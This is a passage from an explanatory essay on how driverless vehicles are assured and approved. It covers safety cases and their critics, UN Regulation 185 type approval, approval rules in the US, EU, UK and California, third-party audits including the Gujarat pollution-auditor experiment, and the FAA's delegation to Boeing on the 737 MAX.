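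Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the armed forces write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. A driverless car has no crew to consult, but depot staff, remote operators and firefighters who have had to move stranded cars may know about hazards that its designers don't.

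### Arguing towards a conclusion

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has made the best-known criticisms of safety cases, including in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of them. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore what contradicts it (confirmation bias). Companies also tend to leave the safety argument until the design is finished, when serious problems are expensive to fix.

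The way a company words the task can change what its engineers look for. If it asks them to show that a car stops for school buses, they will collect examples of the car stopping. If it asks how the car could hit a child near a school bus, they are more likely to test the car with the bus hidden behind a lorry or with the bus's lights off. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

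Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at York, reply that some critics wrongly assume companies write them only at the end of development. Researchers have urged developers since the 1990s to build the argument alongside the design. But they accept that confirmation bias is a danger and that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, consisting largely of interviews and accounts of individual projects. They point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. A direct comparison would be expensive, because a company would have to assure the same system twice.

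One way to counter the bias is to make people argue the other side. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study critical computer systems, built this into a method called Assurance 2.0. Writers must search for defeaters, which are objections to the argument, and record each one. They must then either show that the objection fails or change the system or the argument to deal with it. They can also write a countercase, a complete argument that the top claim is false. A countercase for the school-bus example might begin with broken lights and a remote employee in a hurry. Later reviewers can see which objections the company considered and how it answered them.

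A company that writes its own countercase can still choose weak objections. A stronger countercase would come from someone with full access to the company's data and no stake in the release, such as an engineer working for the regulator.

### Putting a number on confidence

If reviewers could calculate how much confidence an argument justifies, a regulator could set a minimum. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence and found counterexamples to nine. Two of the remaining three had no worked example that the researchers could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

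In one counterexample, an imaginary system has 21 hazards, with fairly good evidence that each is under control. The method scores the claim that the system is safe at 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that it was not under control. The score fell only to 0.77, and the method still accepted the system, because the good evidence about other hazards masked the bad. Next they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, and the score dropped to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

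Doubts about whether engineers had found all the hazards barely changed the result of another method. When confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

A more cautious calculation avoids the masking problem. Suppose the top claim must be true whenever all the smaller claims are true. The probability that the top claim is false is then no more than the sum of the probabilities that each smaller claim is false:

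doubt about the top claim ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

If a reviewer has doubts of 1%, 2%, 2% and 5% about the four claims that support a top claim, the doubt about the top claim is at most the total of these doubts, 10%. This holds even if one cause, such as a bad map, could make several claims false together. A 90% doubt about any single claim would raise the total to at least 90%, however good the other evidence was.

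The reviewer still has to estimate the doubt about each claim, and the sum of those doubts is meaningless if the argument leaves out a necessary claim, such as the one about remote employees. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore apply probabilities only after assessors have judged the argument sound.

Some researchers have proposed writing a safety case's argument in formal logic so that a computer can check it. The computer could catch a claim that doesn't follow from the claims meant to support it, but not a false claim about how realistic a simulator is. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, partly because fewer people could read the argument.

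### Whether reviewers agree

Few published studies test how well people review safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues describe a small study in which two of the researchers separately read three real safety cases and marked the faulty reasoning. In the first, for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, one reviewer found 15 faults and the other 18, but they agreed on only four.

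The reviewers' findings differed partly because the safety case repeated one weak step many times, and one reviewer marked every instance while the other stopped after the first few. But excluding that type of fault, one reviewer found ten faults and the other found three, with none in common.

In a safety case for European air traffic control, one reviewer found ten faults and the other found eight, with four in common. In the third safety case, for a radioactive waste store in Switzerland, one reviewer found three faults but later withdrew one, and the other found none. Both thought this safety case was the most convincing. Reviewers may therefore agree more easily about overall quality than about particular faults.

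The study had only two reviewers, who were not experts on the systems, and its purpose was to collect types of fault, so it can't show how often professional assessors disagree. But it suggests that a single reviewer can miss much of what another would find.

People are also inconsistent in their own judgments. In an experiment by Cyra and Górski, which Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students used a five-point scale to rate how strongly arguments supported their conclusions. When a student rated the same conclusion again, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the type of argument. Experienced assessors might be more consistent.

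Neither experiment used planted flaws. A regulator could plant known errors in a safety case, such as an omitted hazard or a test report for the wrong software version, and count how many its reviewers find. The results would show how much to trust a favourable review. Airports test their security staff similarly, by sending fake weapons through the scanners.

Flaws are probably harder to find in longer safety cases. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. They warn that reviewers of such files may focus on presentation and neglect the argument.

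To test whether language models could help reviewers, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash a set of review rules and asked them to assess safety cases and similar arguments from medicine, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 produced the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use, and the researchers concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

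The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, none of which directly measures the share of real faults a model found. All four models are well out of date. Current models are much more capable and may review far better, but a regulator would need to test them on safety cases with planted flaws before relying on them.

Models can also suggest defeaters for people to investigate, as *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) proposes. This use is safer because an engineer can discard a bad suggestion, and a good one may reveal a hazard nobody had considered.

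Using models to write safety cases is riskier. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) asked whether such proposals had any scientific basis. They quote a US aviation plan in which AI is expected to generate certification documents automatically. A company could then produce thousands of fluent pages in a day, with even less thought than went into the Nimrod safety case. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their own system better, and automation could remove that benefit. If the company and the regulator used the same model, they might also miss the same faults.

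### Tying claims to measurements

A company can find out that a claim is false, even if every reviewer accepted it, by measuring whether the claim holds in service. UL 4600 requires developers to attach such measurements, called safety performance indicators, to their safety cases.

Suppose the company in the school-bus example claims that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. The 3,000 recordings were too few to support this claim, but a fleet that meets 20,000 stopped buses a month can test it quickly. A fleet exactly at the limit would average two violations a month and would have seven or more in fewer than one month in 200, so seven violations in a month would be strong evidence that the claim is false. The company would then have to find which part of the argument had failed and correct it.

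The most useful indicators often come from someone other than the developer, such as a school district, a fire department or an insurer. A car that doesn't recognise a school bus won't record that it drove past one, so the company's own count could stay at zero while violations continued. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded Waymo's cars passing them.

### How objective a safety case can be

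Much of the evidence in a safety case, such as track tests and proofs, can be repeatable, but the final verdict is less so because reviewers must decide whether the evidence is relevant, whether anything is missing and how much risk is acceptable. Standard formats and prompts may reduce disagreement among reviewers, but the few existing experiments give no reason to expect identical verdicts.

Lawmakers could take some of this judgement away from the developer. Adler and Klaes, writing for KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, recommend that regulation focus on the top-level claims in the safety argument and leave the details open. For instance, a law could set a maximum rate at which vehicles pass stopped school buses and let each company choose how to show that it meets the limit.

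The independence of a safety case review depends on who the reviewers are and what power they have. They need access to the raw data, enough time and expertise to challenge the argument, and the authority to delay a release. They can't establish from the document alone whether the safety case is accurate, because its claims must match what happens on the road.

A safety case can open these judgements to inspection, but it can't make them objective. Inspection is limited in practice because safety arguments are generally confidential, as Graydon and Holloway note. If a law requires a company to have a safety case but doesn't give an outsider both the right to read it and the power to reject it, the company can satisfy the law with a document as poor as the Nimrod's.

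## Government approval before release

Type approval gives a government authority the power to reject a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. UN Regulation 185, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026, extends that power to driverless vehicles. An authority must examine the company, its simulations and its safety case before approving the vehicle, and may also test the vehicle.

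At the same session, the forum also adopted Global Technical Regulation 26. It shares a technical foundation with Regulation 185 but differs in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 treaty on mutual recognition, which the EU, Japan and South Korea use, and binds the countries that apply it. The global regulation falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada, and is a template that each country may turn into national law.

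Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations opened the six-month period for objections on 30 July 2026. Unless enough parties object to block it, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 for every party except those that have objected or have said they won't apply it from that date. No manufacturer can hold an approval under it before then. The global text has no equivalent date. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 treaty should begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and give written reasons if it decides it can't.

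### One application, step by step

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that will work in one European city, below 70 km/h and never in snow. It applies to one country's approval authority, which may have a technical service (a testing organisation) do much of the examination.

The company starts by describing the system, including its ODD and its response to failures. A June 2026 amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the kinds of response to describe, such as switching to a backup component or turning off some automated functions. The authority can check part of this description by disconnecting a sensor on a test track and watching where the car stops. The limits of the ODD are harder to check if the company writes "heavy rain" instead of a rate in millimetres per hour. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade group, argues that manufacturers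 already have a reason to be precise, because a loosely defined ODD gives them more conditions to validate.

The next step is an audit of the company's safety management system. Under proposed guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority or its technical service would verify that the company's safety policy covers five subjects: its principles, the risks inherent in automated driving, who is responsible for safety, evidence of commitment, and how the company involves its staff. Two auditors should agree on whether the policy covers these subjects, but they may disagree about whether an engineer who finds a fault a week before launch would feel able to report it.

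The guidance on training shows how drafters can make an audit more repeatable by asking less of companies. An earlier draft called for companies to actively develop and maintain their staff's competence through structured training. A proposal from July 2026 would delete that sentence and have the auditor look for "the existence and maintenance" of training plans. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a plan exists, but a company with a good plan may still have badly trained staff.

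The company must then show that its test environments are credible, especially its simulator, which will supply most of the evidence about rare situations. It has to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. Engineers can measure credibility by running the same scenario in simulation and on a track. If the simulated robotaxi stops in 18 metres on a wet road and the real one takes 21, the simulator is off by 3 metres. Someone still has to decide whether that is close enough, and whether accurate wet braking is any evidence that the simulated pedestrians are accurate too. The Alliance complains that the rules cover even the qualifications of individual staff who run the simulations but set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation.

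The safety case combines these results. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, puts it at the centre of the UN approach. The main UN standard, in the January 2026 draft that the Alliance quotes, requires the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The company must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft does not specify how many scenarios would be enough.

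The proposed guidance also leaves manufacturers to define the careful driver. It asks them to explain how they apply the concept and presumes no single approach to be better than another. Their definition can determine whether a vehicle meets the standard. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 24 metres and misses the pedestrian. One who takes 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. Both reaction times are plausible for a careful person, so a robotaxi that hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h does worse than one careful driver and better than another.

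After reading the safety case, the authority may run confirmatory tests on a track or on public roads. The draft global text leaves these tests "at the option of the Contracting Party" and does not precisely define the scenarios. Their best use may be to check the company's simulations. A small set of tests can reveal that a simulator is often wrong, but it will usually miss rare errors. If a tenth of all the simulated results are badly wrong, an authority that repeats 20 randomly chosen runs on a track has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to 18%.

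Guidance proposed by SAE would require a root cause analysis of any collision the car has during testing. If the automated system contributed to the collision, the company would have to show that it had dealt with the cause in the final version before receiving approval.

The authority then grants or refuses approval, and the other countries applying the regulation recognise any approval it grants. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that only receive an approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting it, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Australia, a party to the 1958 treaty, doesn't issue type approvals, so it depends on examinations carried out by other countries.

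The draft requires a car to comply with the traffic rules of the area where it operates, so even a recognized approval for one city is poor evidence that the car is suitable for another with different signs and priority rules. The drafting group has listed a review of the recognition provisions as future work.

### What the authority can measure

The UN rules rely little on pass/fail criteria, but they do contain some measurable provisions. For example, an annex to the global text includes a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared. But most of the important requirements combine something an authority can measure with something it has to judge. The table is based on the January draft and the proposed guidance.

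| Requirement | What the authority can measure or tick off | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Audited safety management system | Whether the policy covers the listed subjects and training plans exist | Whether people follow the procedures under pressure |
| Credible simulation | The difference between simulated and real results | How large a difference matters |
| Driving at least as safe as a careful human's | How the car compares with the company's chosen model driver | Whether the company chose a reasonable model |
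| Driving behaviour that causes no collisions | Whether the car hit anything during tests | Which party caused a collision |
| Compliance with traffic rules | Speed, and stops at red lights | Rules that call for discretion, such as when to give way to a hesitant driver |
| No unreasonable disruption to traffic | How many seconds the car delayed others | How long a delay is unreasonable |
| Data storage | Whether the authority can retrieve the data through a standard interface | Very little |

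The requirements on traffic flow and emergency vehicles cover failures that a rule only about crashes would miss, such as blocking a fire engine. But they set no maximum delay, so an authority that measured a 40-second delay could not use them to judge whether it was too long.

Even writing definitions requires judgement. In May, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. An annex to the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

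### Problems that governments have raised

In a paper of 30 September 2026, Britain pointed out that Regulation 185's requirements and its assessment provisions don't match. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, which catalogues the forum's documents, some requirements have no specific assessment provision, some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement, and in other places the wording differs. Britain asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into the other sections, remove it or leave it unchanged.

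If a regulation doesn't say how to assess a requirement, each authority has to invent its own check. Suppose a rule required a car to respond suitably to roadworks but gave no assessment method. One authority might read the company's test summary, while another might take the car to three building sites. Both could report that they had assessed the requirement, but their approvals would mean different things.

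In an end-to-end driving system, a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Japan's paper notes that this can make a car more flexible and less dependent on detailed maps, but that the model's decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Older driving software instead works in stages: one part detects a cyclist, another predicts the cyclist's path and a third plans the car's response. After a mistake, an investigator can often see which stage failed.

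Several steps in the approval process are harder to complete for end-to-end systems. A company can't easily show that it has corrected the cause of a collision if nobody can identify that cause. It can retrain the model and show that the car now handles the same scene, but the fault may remain in a slightly different one. Track tests are also harder to repeat, because small changes in light or position alter the images the model receives and might change its decision. Japan proposed that the drafting group list the issues and discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements before amending the text.

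In October, the Netherlands suggested that manufacturers run an audited AI management system covering their data, model development, testing and changes, instead of needing approval for each model update. This would suit software that changes often, but the assurance would depend even more on the company's procedures and less on the car itself.

The forum's guidance document, which explains the rules without adding obligations, is also unfinished. Its drafters worked through nearly 60 requested changes at a July meeting in Brussels. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum may adopt the document in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. The first applicants may therefore have to work with a draft. Some governments wanted to finish the guidance sooner, but others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

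Workshops on applying the rules began on 15 October and will run until November 2028. The group responsible for amending the rules was due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

### Why the rules fit poorly with American law

NHTSA can't copy the global text into a federal safety standard, because American law requires objective terms. The Alliance supported adoption of the text but listed provisions it thinks would fail this requirement. It objects that the careful-driver standard has no measurable baseline. It considers "shall not cause collisions" impossible to guarantee, given blocked sensors, other people's behaviour and the physics of braking. State and local traffic laws often require discretion, so a federal standard that required cars to obey them would not be objective either.

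The Alliance recommends replacing the careful driver standard, at least for now, with the absence of unreasonable risk. This would give manufacturers more leeway because it allows for unavoidable collisions, but it is no easier to measure.

The Alliance's objection to prior review has a firmer legal basis. Prior review amounts to type approval, and the Alliance says NHTSA has neither the statutory power nor the technical staff for it. The Alliance suggests a separate regulation on documents, with audits instead of approval before sale. It also warns that American courts give people who sue a company wide access to its internal papers. A frank list of a car's possible failures would help both safety reviewers and injured people's lawyers, so companies may write less frankly unless the law protects such analyses. But lawsuits are one way the public finds out what a company knew, and this protection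 would limit what they reveal.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, agrees that the careful-driver standard needs objective criteria, but it wants NHTSA or independent experts to evaluate safety cases, which could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants driverless cars to meet the ordinary federal standards in addition to having a safety case, so that a company can't use a claim of overall safety to avoid a specific test.

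For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on possible chapters on topics including safety cases, management systems, emergency crews, roadworks and remote assistance. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, and the agency plans to release drafts chapter by chapter. It is also removing obstacles in the old standards. For example, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposes dropping the requirement that vehicles without manual controls display the selected gear.

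The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would go further by making safety cases a legal requirement. It would also let each manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year under exemptions from existing standards, up from 2,500. Requiring safety cases would give NHTSA more to inspect, but would not by itself require an authority to approve the cars before they go on the road. The requirement's value would therefore depend on whether NHTSA had the staff to read the safety cases and was willing to act on them.

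China belongs to the same treaty as the United States but has used the draft global text differently. Its representative told the forum in January that its national regulation builds on that text and adds more detailed provisions.

### Approval in Europe, Britain and California

The European Union already has its own approval rules for driverless vehicles in force, under Regulation 2022/1426. A consolidated version dated 24 March 2026 includes later amendments. As first adopted, the rules covered only small series, which for cars meant up to 1,500 of a type each year. Like the UN rules, they require an audited management system and evidence about simulations, but they also set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use.

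The EU rules suggest a figure for acceptable risk of one death per ten million hours of operation. Under the zero-failure formula, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met this limit. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, almost three times the distance Waymo had driven without human drivers by June 2026. No applicant could provide such a record before release, so the authority has to accept a prediction based largely on simulation. The figure is only an example, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. The authority therefore still has to judge the evidence, even with a number in the law. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, has published an interpretation of the regulation with an appendix on assessing the credibility of simulations.

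Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it decides that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on particular kinds of road. Ordinary type approval does not include this decision. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for better road safety overall. The company that seeks authorisation is responsible for how the vehicle drives after it is authorised, and an operator needs a licence if nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it.

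The Act also makes it a crime for such a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if someone is then killed or seriously injured. When approval is based on the developer's own file, the authority can't look for a test result it doesn't know exists, but managers who risk prosecution have a strong reason to disclose it. The threat is less effective when a company has chosen not to run the test. Much of the scheme depends on secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government said it expected to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

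In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle standards, but states control who may drive on their roads, so California can require approval before release. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a backup driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. For a deployment permit, the manufacturer describes its ODD and certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. The department can refuse, restrict or suspend a permit. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

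In April 2025 the department proposed tougher rules that would require a safety case and at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars, or 500,000 for heavy lorries. The minimum for cars is easy to check but provides little evidence about injury risk. Human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, at the rate Waymo uses for comparison. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have an 83% chance of finishing the stage without an injury crash, and a fleet with five times the injury crash rate would have a 39% chance. The requirement is better understood as a way to make companies gain experience, and any conclusion about safety would have to come from the details of what happened during those miles.

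### Whether two authorities would agree

An approval authority can itself interview engineers, inspect the data recorder, cover a sensor and repeat a sample of tests. But it receives the list of hazards, the scenario catalogue, the driving logs and the simulator from the manufacturer. It can ask for the raw data behind any result, but it needs staff who can analyse them. The Alliance claims that "no jurisdiction currently possesses the technical capacity" to assess safety cases in the depth the global text envisages. The Alliance has an interest in saying so, since its members would prefer not to wait for approval. Germany's authority has been approving automated driving on motorways since 2021, but that is a much narrower task than assessing a robotaxi in a city.

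The review may also include someone chosen by the company. The draft calls for an independent review of the safety case but, according to the Alliance, doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are separate from the development team. If a carmaker buys its driving software from a supplier, the authority may have less direct access to the evidence. Britain has examined approving such software separately from the vehicle and found that this could avoid repeated assessments, but that a supplier might withhold information and legal responsibility might become unclear.

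Two authorities would probably agree about a missing document or a failed braking test. They have much less reason to agree about whether the company chose a suitable model driver or covered enough scenarios, because the rules leave those questions open. In the small experiments on safety case reviews, two readers found mostly different faults, which also suggests that authorities could disagree. No authority has made a decision under Regulation 185 yet, so there is no evidence from the regulation itself.

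Disagreement matters more when countries recognise one another's approvals, because the most lenient authority can decide for all of them. Suppose each of five authorities has an 80% chance of rejecting an unsafe car, and each decides independently. If the manufacturer could apply to them in turn, it would have a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. EU law allows a manufacturer to apply for a given vehicle type in only one member state, but the manufacturer can still choose the state it expects to be easiest.

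The forum's workshops on applying the rules could measure the problem before many cars are approved under them. Several authorities could independently assess the same anonymised application, then compare their decisions and reasons. If they disagreed about the model driver, the forum could specify a reaction time. If they disagreed about whether the simulator was accurate enough, it could set a maximum error for particular manoeuvres. Agreement would still not prove that the car was safe, because all the authorities would be relying on the same file from the company. The organisers should therefore plant a few known faults in the file and count how many each authority finds.

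## Audits and certification by third parties

An approval authority rarely has enough engineers to examine every company itself, so it may rely on outside auditors and testing firms. Under UN Regulation 185, for example, a technical service can carry out the management-system audit. In most fields the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

### What an auditor examines

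Suppose a robotaxi company has a written procedure for software updates. Engineers must run each update through 10,000 simulated scenarios, a safety engineer who didn't write the update must review the failures, and a manager must sign the release. An auditor compares this procedure with the standard the company claims to follow and interviews some of the people who use it. She then picks a sample of past updates and looks in the files for each one's test report, review and signature. She may also inspect the product, for instance by checking that the software in a parked car matches the version in the records.

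Auditors who check only a sample of files can miss updates that were never reviewed. If 5% of updates went unreviewed, a random sample of 25 files has a 72% chance of including at least one. If 1% went unreviewed, the chance is 22%.

The auditor's report lists departures from the standard, known as nonconformities, and the company must correct serious ones to get or keep its certificate. A certificate under ISO 9001, the most widely used quality standard, confirms that a company's management system conforms to it within a stated scope. The certificate does not cover the product, and the rules for certification bodies forbid a company to use the mark in a way that suggests it does. Financial auditors likewise offer only "reasonable assurance" that accounts contain no material misstatement, which means a high level of confidence but no guarantee.

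A clean audit of a robotaxi company is evidence that the company follows its update procedure, but it doesn't measure how often the updated cars fail to detect a pedestrian. A track test measures the car's performance directly, but only for the software version tested. Auditing the procedure has an advantage for software that changes every few weeks, because a good procedure can catch faults in future updates. To find out whether it does, someone would have to covertly submit faulty updates and count how many the procedure stops.

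### Work that leaves a record

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) after auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. He argued that an organisation first has to make itself auditable by creating things an auditor can check, such as written controls and performance measures. The auditor then mostly checks the organisation's system for controlling its work, and checks the work itself only indirectly.

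Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In one, a separate department produces the paperwork and everyone else carries on as before. In the other, people change their work to suit the audit. If auditors count how many hazards a robotaxi company closes each month, its engineers have a reason to work on the hazards that are easiest to close. Auditors can't count an engineer's suspicion that the cars behave oddly near tram stops until somebody writes it down.

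He also pointed out that good and bad audits are hard to tell apart, since both produce a signed report. When an audited organisation fails, people usually demand more auditing. His argument explains how audits can become detached from the work they are supposed to check, but not how often this happens. It also has to be weighed against the benefit of records, without which no outsider could check anything.

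In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers at Griffith University, distinguish between the two terms in the title. "Safety work" is what organisations do in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, training sessions and audits. The "safety of work" is whether an organisation's ordinary operations hurt people. Companies usually assume that more safety work makes their operations safer, but they seldom test this. Safety work can continue even if it doesn't make operations safer, because it has other uses, such as reassuring managers and satisfying customers and regulators.

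A robotaxi company might hold a workshop on dirty sensors and then fit a device that cleans them. The device changes what happens on the road, while the workshop's minutes show outsiders that the company takes the problem seriously. An auditor will find the minutes whether or not anyone fitted the device. The workshop may have led to the device, so Rae and Provan don't conclude that workshops are useless, but they want evidence of the connection.

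### An experiment on pollution auditors

Such evidence exists for one kind of audit, that of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

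The rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

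The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks of the auditor's visit.
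- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of these factories as over the limit, while the repeat readings put 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants combined, derived from the study's estimates.

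| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

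About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

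Accurate audits changed behaviour where penalties were likely to follow. The factories that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of its actions against factories at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against factories just over it.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, and warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

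Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. The regulator's new guidelines require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the guidelines also require double-checks of auditors' work. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also assign auditors at random, but leave auditors' fees and the payment method to later guidelines.

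### What carries over to software

The repeat readings worked because a second team could sample the same chimney with the same kind of equipment and compare the two results. Some evidence about driving software can be checked in a similar way. A regulator could rerun a random 5% of a company's simulations on the stored software version, have other people relabel some of its camera recordings, or compare its crash reports with insurers' records. An auditor who had copied the company's figures without checking them would then risk being caught.

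No instrument can measure whether a list of hazards is complete or whether a simulated pedestrian is realistic enough. If two auditors disagree about either, nobody knows which is right. Paying auditors for agreement would reward conventional opinions, and an auditor who noticed an unusual hazard could lose money by reporting it. The regulator could avoid this problem by testing auditors on known faults planted in the file, though only for the kinds of fault it thought to plant.

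Random assignment and central payment don't depend on measurement, so a law could require both for safety case reviewers. On their own they might achieve less than they did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues think the parts of that reform reinforced one another, since an auditor with a secure fee and no fear of a repeat check could keep the money and do little work. A reviewer may also need months to understand one company's driving system, and for complex work like this the researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. If only three or four firms are competent to do the work, each may hope to sell the company other services later, whoever pays for the audit.

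The experiment is strong evidence that a conflict of interest can corrupt even simple measurements, and that changing who hires and pays the auditor, together with repeat checks, can largely correct the problem. It does not show whether an honest auditor can judge complex software well.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its checking. It authorises a unit inside the company, whose members decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules. They know the aircraft far better than most outsiders could, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them.

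Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the tail. In the original design, it acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees each time it acted. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the airflow, and could act repeatedly if that sensor failed.

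The FAA first reviewed a milder version of MCAS and later delegated most of the remaining approvals to Boeing, including the safety assessment that covered the system. Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result, and that it found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. The FAA staff who set pilot training requirements didn't know that MCAS now worked at low speed, and they agreed to leave it out of the manuals.

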